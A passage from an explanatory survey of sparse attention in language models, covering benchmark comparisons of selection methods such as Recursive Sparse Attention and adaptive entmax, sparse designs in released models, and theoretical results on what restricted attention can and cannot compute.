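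The method also renumbers positions. If a search ended with only tokens 48 to 63 and 900,000 to 900,015, the model would number them 0 to 31, leaving no gap between the two groups. Since no level has more than 4,096 candidates, the distances between positions always stay within the model's training range.

The researchers compared it with several alternatives on all 13 tasks of the RULER benchmark. They trained the all-to-all, DSA and MoBA (Mixture of Block Attention) versions on the same texts. MoBA selects blocks by their average keys. YaRN and DCA extend a model's range of positions, YaRN by rescaling the rotations of rotary encoding and DCA by renumbering positions so that distances stay within the training range. All the sparse methods could read the same number of items at each length.

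| Method | 32,000 | 131,000 | 524,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all + YaRN | 94.5 | 80.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All-to-all + DCA | 94.6 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| DSA + DCA | 95.2 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 36.8 | 22.6 |
| MoBA + DCA | 81.8 | 37.9 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 7.2 |
| InfiniteHiP (no training) | 79.6 | 63.7 | 49.4 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| Recursive Sparse Attention | 94.7 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 49.3 |

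Selection alone doesn't explain the advantage. With the same DCA positions, DSA did slightly worse than all-to-all attention at every length beyond 32,000 tokens, and MoBA did much worse. Familiar distances are necessary but aren't enough on their own, since DCA provides them to all three. With ordinary rotary positions, Recursive Sparse Attention's score fell from 95.2 at 32,000 tokens to 1.0 at 131,000.

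Much of the remaining gain comes from the learned summaries. When Wang and colleagues removed the nonlinear part of the network that forms them, the score at a million tokens fell by 23.4 points. The score rose when the search kept 512 nodes per level instead of 256, so reading less was not an advantage in itself. This doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues' result for 64 chunks, because Leng and colleagues changed how much the model read during training, while Wang and colleagues changed it only afterwards.

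The method is also faster on long texts. With 524,000 tokens, it processed the prompt in 80 seconds instead of 257 and wrote each new token in 6.1 milliseconds instead of 23.4. At 32,000 tokens, processing the prompt took slightly longer than with all-to-all attention. On six benchmarks with short texts, no score fell by more than 1.8 points.

### Giving irrelevant tokens zero weight

Entmax, the replacement for softmax introduced earlier, selects tokens in a different way. It computes every score, then gives token $i$ the weight

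$$p_i = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha - 1)\,s_i - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and scores of 1, 0 and −2, the entmax weights are about 0.83, about 0.17 and exactly 0. Softmax would give about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Adding another thousand tokens with a score of −2 leaves the entmax weights unchanged but lowers the top token's softmax weight to about 0.02.

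A fixed threshold rule can exclude too much. Among more tokens, the highest of many random scores tends to be higher, which raises the threshold and may cut off tokens that matter. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* therefore introduces an adaptive version that multiplies all scores by

$$\delta + \beta(\log n)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax. The model computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for each head and token, so some heads can become sharper as the text grows and others less sharp.

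Small models trained on 64-token sequences show how the two ideas contribute. In the recall task, the models had to return the values stored under several keys. The table gives the percentage of sequences they answered entirely correctly, at multiples of the training length.

| Attention | Recall, 256× | Recall, 1,024× | Reversing, 4× | Sorting, 4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
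| Softmax with scaling by length | 90.6 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best 32 tokens only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Entmax | 66.8 | 9.3 | 28.5 | 57.8 |
| Adaptive entmax | 99.0 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 79.7 |

(The paper's discussion gives 96.4% for adaptive entmax on recall at 256 times the training length, but its table of results has 99.0%.)

On recall at 256 times the training length, plain entmax did worse than softmax, while scaling alone helped. On reversing and sorting, scaling alone did not help, and the gains came from exact zeros. Every method, including the combination of the two, failed completely at sorting lists eight times as long as those in training.

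The same pattern appeared in language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. On the simplest retrieval test at 16,000 tokens, adaptive entmax scored 97.4%, scaled softmax 75.2%, plain entmax 1.2% and softmax 0.8%. On a harder version at 8,000 tokens, adaptive entmax scored only 25.4%, though softmax scored zero. Entmax still compares each query with every token, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search.

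### Sparse attention in released models

By late 2026, several large models used some form of selection. DeepSeek-V4, which accepts a million tokens, alternates between two types of layer. One type compresses the stored keys and values, then selects among them with DSA. The other compresses them much more heavily and reads all of the result. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, the selecting layers compress the text fourfold. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a version compressed 128 times. For a million tokens, a selecting layer therefore reads entries that represent about 2,000 tokens, while a layer of the other type reads about 7,800 entries that cover the whole text.

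GLM-5.3-Flash combines sparse attention with layers that keep a fixed-size memory of the text. MiniMax presented its own sparse attention as a response to the shortage of fast memory when it announced its M4 model in December 2026, according to DoNews' *MiniMax发布M4大模型并自研稀疏注意力机制* (2026). The attention layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, however, still read every token.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for keys and values with a million-token context. V3.2 is already sparse, so these figures compare one sparse design with another. The report also finds that V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most benchmarks before fine-tuning, despite having fewer parameters. But the V4 models were also trained with a new optimiser and have other architectural changes, so the better scores don't show how selection affects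 quality.

Results from controlled comparisons of smaller models are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests at 32,000 tokens, DSA matched all-to-all attention and MoBA scored about 13 points lower. The Latent Sparse Attention paper compares models with about 500 million parameters, trained from scratch, on RULER at 128,000 tokens. All-to-all attention scored 34.7, Latent Sparse Attention 32.2 and Native Sparse Attention (NSA) 19.2. NSA is an earlier DeepSeek design that combines compressed blocks, selected blocks and a window. Mao and colleagues, by contrast, cite NSA, DSA and MoBA as evidence that training with sparsity can preserve or improve quality. The less favourable results for NSA and MoBA come from researchers with competing designs, who may have tuned NSA and MoBA less carefully than their own methods.

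Another experiment from the Latent Sparse Attention team suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right tokens. When each query in Qwen3.8-27B read only the 512 tokens that mattered most, the model kept 98% of its RULER accuracy at 128,000 tokens. Identifying those 512 exactly required scoring every token, so this wasn't a usable method, but it shows that each query needs only a small part of the text for these tests.

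### Finding facts and combining them

RULER consists mostly of retrieval, and an average over its tasks can hide how a model does on the rest. At a million tokens, Recursive Sparse Attention and the best all-to-all model had these scores:

| Task | Recursive Sparse Attention | All-to-all + DCA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve several facts | 90.6 | 26.6 |
| Follow a chain of variables | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Hardest retrieval among many keys | 6.2 | 0.0 |
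| Answer a question from one passage | 31.2 | 6.2 |
| Answer a question from several passages | 6.2 | 0.0 |

With 16 questions per task, a score of 6.2 means one right answer. Following variables takes several steps, but each is an exact lookup of a name. Questions in ordinary language are harder because the relevant passage may use different words. The low score on questions about a single passage shows that combining facts isn't the only difficulty. At 131,000 tokens, where both kinds of question were still manageable, Recursive Sparse Attention had no clear advantage over all-to-all attention.

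Mao and colleagues' results on ordinary documents support the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter model with gists averaged 41.3 on three sets of questions about single documents, against 38.9 with all-to-all attention. On three sets that require facts from several documents, it averaged 43.8, against 47.5 with all-to-all attention. One plausible reason is that the second fact may have little in common with the question, so its chunk gets a low score until the model has found the first fact.

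Selection can still help when a text is far beyond a model's normal range. Wang and colleagues tested methods on multiple-choice questions about novels of 70,000 to 746,000 tokens. Recursive Sparse Attention scored 66.8%, and all-to-all attention with DCA scored 62.4%. InfiniteHiP, which needs no training, scored 66.4%, so the learned tree helped much less on the novels than on RULER.

The Latent Sparse Attention team built a harder test by hiding invented findings among hundreds of real research papers. A later paper might correct a result and rename the method while other papers still cited the old value, so a model had to connect several passages to answer. At ten million tokens, ten times its official limit, Qwen3.8-27B scored 29.1 with selection and 19.8 with all-to-all attention.

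## What can a model no longer compute when attention is restricted?

Restricting attention can make a computation impossible for a model in two ways. A fact may need more layers than the model has to reach the token that uses it, or too many facts may have to pass through the same state. Both limits are easiest to see if we treat tokens as nodes in a graph and attention links as edges.

### How far a fact can travel

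Information crosses one link per layer. Suppose the output at the last token of a million-token text depends on a fact in the first token. If each token attends only to the 4,096 tokens before it, the fact takes 245 layers to arrive, since 999,999 divided by 4,096 is a little over 244. If one token is a hub, linked to and from all the others, two layers are enough, because the hub attends to the first token in one layer and the last token attends to the hub in the next. If the tokens are the leaves of a binary tree, the fact takes about 20 layers to reach the root and another 20 to come back down, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million.

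In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) recommend a pattern in which each token reads the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. Every distance is a sum of powers of two, so information can travel 13 places in hops of 8, 4 and 1. Any distance below a million takes at most 19 hops.

The last column of the table gives the number of different states that can carry information from the first half of the text to the second in one layer.

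| Pattern | Tokens each token reads | Layers for the longest trip | States crossing the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | up to 1,000,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Window | 4,096 | 245 | 4,096 |
| Hub | 1 (the hub reads all) | 2 | 1 |
| Binary tree | at most 3 | about 40 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8… places back | at most 20 | 19 | 500,000 |

The hub and the tree need links in both directions. In a left-to-right model, a hub at the start of the text can't attend to later tokens, and a hub at the end can't pass information to earlier ones.

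### Why a short path can still fail

The hub has the shortest path of the restricted patterns, but everything has to pass through its state. Suppose the state holds 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Each of the 500,000 tokens in the first half of the text holds a random bit, and each token in the second half must output the bit of its partner in the first half. The hub needs at least eight rounds to pass on all 500,000 bits, whatever encoding the model uses. All-to-all attention can do it in one layer, because each token reads its partner directly.

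A window has the opposite problem. Its path is long, but 4,096 states can cross the midpoint at once.

Linear attention, the family of fixed-memory designs that includes gated DeltaNet, has a bottleneck of the same kind. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, consider a text that lists a table of $n$ entries, each a number from 1 to $n$, and then asks for one of them. The model doesn't know which entry it will need, so its memory must distinguish all $n^n$ possible tables. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer, $d$ numbers per head and $p$ bits per number, this requires

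$$L\,H\,d(d+1)\,p \;\ge\; n \log_2 n$$

A model with 32 layers, 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has about 270 million bits of such memory. A table of a million entries takes about 20 million bits, and the bound only rules out tables with more than about 11.5 million entries. Trained models may well fail on smaller tables, because they may not use their memory efficiently.

Written reasoning steps don't raise this limit. The model writes them after it has read the table, so they can contain only what is still in its memory.

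### When a few links per token are enough

Several theorems show that sparse attention is universal, which means that for every continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another, some choice of weights comes as close to it as desired. If $F$ is the target function, $K$ a bounded set of inputs of a fixed length and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error, there is a transformer $\hat F$ with

$$\left(\int_K \lVert \hat F(X) - F(X) \rVert^p \, dX\right)^{1/p} < \varepsilon$$

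Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, list the conditions of an early theorem of this kind:

- Every token attends to itself.
- The links contain a path that visits all the tokens in order.
- Over several layers, information from every token can reach every other, directly or through intermediaries.

Some patterns meet these conditions with a total number of links proportional to the length of the text, not to its square.

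The proof in *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs only the last condition. Attention has to give every token a state that depends on the whole input. After enough layers, the state of "the" in "the dog barked" must differ from its state in "the dog slept". The feedforward network can then turn each distinct state into the right output.

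The attention pattern may change from layer to layer. The number of attention layers needed equals the number of hops, so all-to-all attention needs one layer, the hub needs two, and a window that reaches 4,096 tokens in both directions needs 245. The theorem requires a path from every token to every other, so it doesn't cover models that generate text from left to right.

The attention pattern can also introduce a symmetry. A two-sided window is the same when the text is reversed, so without position information the model can't determine which end is the beginning. Adding position vectors removes this restriction. A lack of position numbers also prevents pair states from settling some systems of parity equations.

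### What "enough" leaves out

The universality result assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which removes the bottleneck at the hub. The digits 3, 1 and 4 fit into the single number 0.314, and a million digits fit into one number with a million decimal places, but not into a 16-bit number.

Restricting attention can also require a deeper model. Cheng and colleagues count the attention layers but allow as many feedforward layers as the function requires. According to Abbasi and Hooshmand, sparse attention can imitate one all-to-all layer with a fixed number of extra layers. A model that has to do this for every layer becomes several times as deep, which may cancel much of the saving from sparse attention.

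The error in the formula is an average, so the model may still be far off on a small set of inputs. The theorem also fixes the input length and allows different weights for each length, so it has no bearing on length generalisation. It does not show that training would find the weights or how many examples that would take.

### Averages and exact items

Limits appear once the numbers of bits and layers are fixed. Ye, He and colleagues prove one for a single layer of chunk selection in which the chunk (or block) summaries also contribute to the output. They describe it as a limit on tasks that need uniform attention to all tokens. Averaging is the obvious example, but it is a problem only for selection.

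The average of 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 4, 1 and 7 is 4. A layer that reads only two of these numbers can't compute the average reliably, because adding 8 to an unread number raises the average by 1 but leaves the layer's output unchanged. Summaries solve this problem. If the layer averages each pair of neighbours, it gets 4, 4, 4 and 4, which also average 4.

The proof therefore uses a different task, called 2-Sum. For each number, the model must decide whether it and some earlier number add up to a multiple of a fixed number, such as 10. If the current number is 3, an earlier 7 works. The blocks (1, 7) and (3, 5) have identical summaries because both average 4, but only the first contains a 7, so the scores can't show which block to read. If there are more blocks than the layer may read, it can miss the one containing the 7.

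A better summary than the average could tell these blocks apart. The theorem covers every possible summary and requires it to have enough bits to identify the set of numbers in its block. For a block of $b$ numbers between 1 and $n$, that means

$$\text{bits per summary} \;\ge\; \log_2 \binom{n}{b}$$

For 64 numbers up to a million, this is about 980 bits, far less than the 65,536 bits of the state above. The limit would rule out a solution only once blocks reached nearly 8,000 numbers. For blocks of the usual size, a model is more likely to fail because it has learned poor summaries than because good ones can't exist.

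A layer that scores every token separately, like DeepSeek Sparse Attention, avoids this limit because it can search for a 7 directly and needs to read only the best match. All-to-all attention solves 2-Sum with one head that uses three numbers per token.

How much selection loses in practice depends on how evenly a model spreads its attention. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, measured this loss in GPT-2 on texts of 1,024 tokens. Keeping the 32 tokens with the highest scores lost 20% of the attention weight on average, compared with 63% for a window of 32 tokens and 97% for 32 random tokens. Any choice of 32 tokens would lose 97% if the weight were perfectly even, so attention in GPT-2 is clearly far from even, although an average can hide individual heads that spread their weight widely.

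### Several layers of selection

Stacking layers quickly increases the number of tokens that each token can draw on. If each token selects 2,048 others per layer, two layers can draw on more than four million. But a model that can reach every token may still be unable to compute what it needs from them. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) shows this with a task known as Andreev's function.

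The input contains a table of random bits and several blocks of address bits. The parity of each block gives one digit of an address, and the answer is the table entry at that address. For example, suppose the entries at addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the blocks are 11 and 10. The first block has an even number of 1s, which gives 0, and the second has an odd number, which gives 1, so the address is 01 and the answer is 1.

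All-to-all attention needs two layers. The first adds up all the blocks, and its feedforward network then computes the parities. The second looks up the entry. With selection, the model has to combine the address bits over several layers before it can determine which entry to fetch. Ding compares this to debugging, where a programmer may have to trace calls through many files to learn which function to inspect.

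Let $N$ be the number of table entries, $k$ the number of tokens that each token reads per layer, $L$ the number of layers and $B$ the number of bits in a state. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a model that is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ on random inputs must satisfy

$$k^{L-1} B \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon^2 N$$

If the left side is far smaller than $N$, the model does little better than guessing. This is stronger than the usual lower bound, which shows only that a model fails on some inputs.

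The proof fixes most of the address bits at random and leaves the table untouched. High-scoring tokens whose bits are now fixed soon fill the $k$ places in a token's attention, so its state can depend on only a few of the bits that are still free. Repeating this layer by layer makes nearly all the states constant just before the last layer, so the rest of the computation has a short description. But running that description on every setting of the free bits would recover much of the table, which is impossible because a random table has no short description.

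Ding also proves that selection can solve the task perfectly once $k^{L-1}$ is at least $N$ and a state can hold the address. For $k = 2{,}048$ and a million entries, three layers are enough. Large models have dozens of layers, so this theorem doesn't prevent them from solving the task. The limit applies when the number of layers stays fixed as the text keeps growing.

In the paper's subtitle, Ding asks whether sparse attention explains why open-weight models are falling behind closed ones. According to the paper, the gap grew from about three months in October 2025 to about six in late 2026, while most major open-weight developers were adopting sparse attention. This is only a correlation, and Ding accepts that computing power and training data also play a part. The paper also doesn't establish what kind of attention the closed models use.

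### Mixing full and linear attention

Many recent models alternate all-to-all layers with cheaper linear ones. Ye, He and colleagues tested in theory whether additional linear layers can make up for missing all-to-all layers, using a chain of lookups listed in an inconvenient order. A text might first give the city of every office, then the office of every employee, and finally ask in which city Ana works. When the model reads the first table, it doesn't yet know which office matters. (The formal task also supplies part of each later lookup key at the very end.)

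For a chain of $L$ lookups, $L+1$ all-to-all layers with fairly small states are enough. A model with only $L-1$ all-to-all layers fails on long enough inputs, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each one. For two lookups, for example, a model with one all-to-all layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails on such inputs.

However, an earlier theorem shows that $L$ all-to-all layers alone also fail. The new result therefore shows that linear layers are a very poor substitute for the missing all-to-all layers. It doesn't show that mixing the two types harms a model that has enough all-to-all layers.

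With 65,536 bits per state and two lookups, the theorem also applies only to texts of at least $65{,}536^{1{,}024}$ tokens, a number with nearly 5,000 digits. The two kinds of attention do differ in principle, but this proof can't establish a limit that any actual model would reach.

### Reading one token at a time

All these lower bounds except the one for linear attention's memory concern a single pass through the model. Writing out reasoning steps gives the model further passes, so the single-pass bounds do not directly apply.

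*Big Bird* (2020) gives an early result of this kind. It proves that a form of sparse attention can simulate any Turing machine, but the model must write extra output to do so. Looking up a symbol from its earlier output takes roughly $\sqrt{i}$ intermediate steps at position $i$, or about 1,000 after a million tokens.

Li and Wang reduce this cost with their fixed distances. A head that always looks $m$ tokens back works like a queue of length $m$, in which each symbol comes out $m$ steps after it went in. A program that needs a symbol from the middle of the queue has to wait for it, so the construction uses queues of several sizes and keeps the most recently used symbols in the short ones. If the Turing machine has $k$ tapes and uses $s$ cells of memory, and the transformer has $K$ heads over all its layers, each step of the machine takes on the order of

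$$s^{6k/K}$$

written tokens. For two tapes and a million cells, that is about 1,000 tokens with 24 heads and about 10 with 72, apart from a constant factor.

Brösamle and Eckstein go further in one respect, because each head in their simulation of a Turing machine could read just one token per query without changing the output. Either a single token has the highest score, or all the tokens that tie for it carry the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the head reads. The model writes a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input. The model's width and depth grow with the logarithm of the running time, or of the memory used if the model writes summaries.

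This result holds for their particular constructions with hand-set weights. It doesn't mean that any trained model could switch to reading one token per query without loss. (Their Sudoku experiments, in which models did learn a long procedure, used ordinary softmax attention.)

### Why the results don't conflict

The theorems make different assumptions about what a model may use.

| Result | Computation allowed | Size of a state | Conclusion |
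|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One pass, with enough layers to connect all tokens | Unlimited precision | Approximates any continuous function at a fixed length |
| Ye, He and colleagues, sparse attention | One pass, one layer | Limited | Fails at 2-Sum if a summary can't identify its block's contents |
| Ding | One pass, fixed number of layers | Limited | Close to guessing on Andreev's function if the table is large enough |
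| Brösamle and Eckstein | As many written steps as the program needs | Grows slowly with the length of the computation | Runs any program with one token read per head |

A model can overcome the limit on a single layer by using more layers or by writing out intermediate steps. To average the eight numbers using more layers, each token could read one other token per layer and add that token's total to its own. It reads the token one place back in the first layer, two places back in the second, and four places back in the third. The last token's total grows from 7 to 8, then 16, then 32, and dividing by 8 gives the correct average of 4. A million numbers would take 20 layers. A model with only a few layers could instead write out a running total, which would take about a million tokens.

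Both methods work because a total takes up little space, however many numbers have gone into it. In 2-Sum, a later question may concern any of the earlier numbers, so no short summary is enough. The model has to find the right number among the original tokens.

Reading one token takes little compute, but Brösamle and Eckstein's construction still has to find a token with the highest score. Methods that avoid scoring every token search only approximately, and a single wrong lookup can make every later step of the program wrong.
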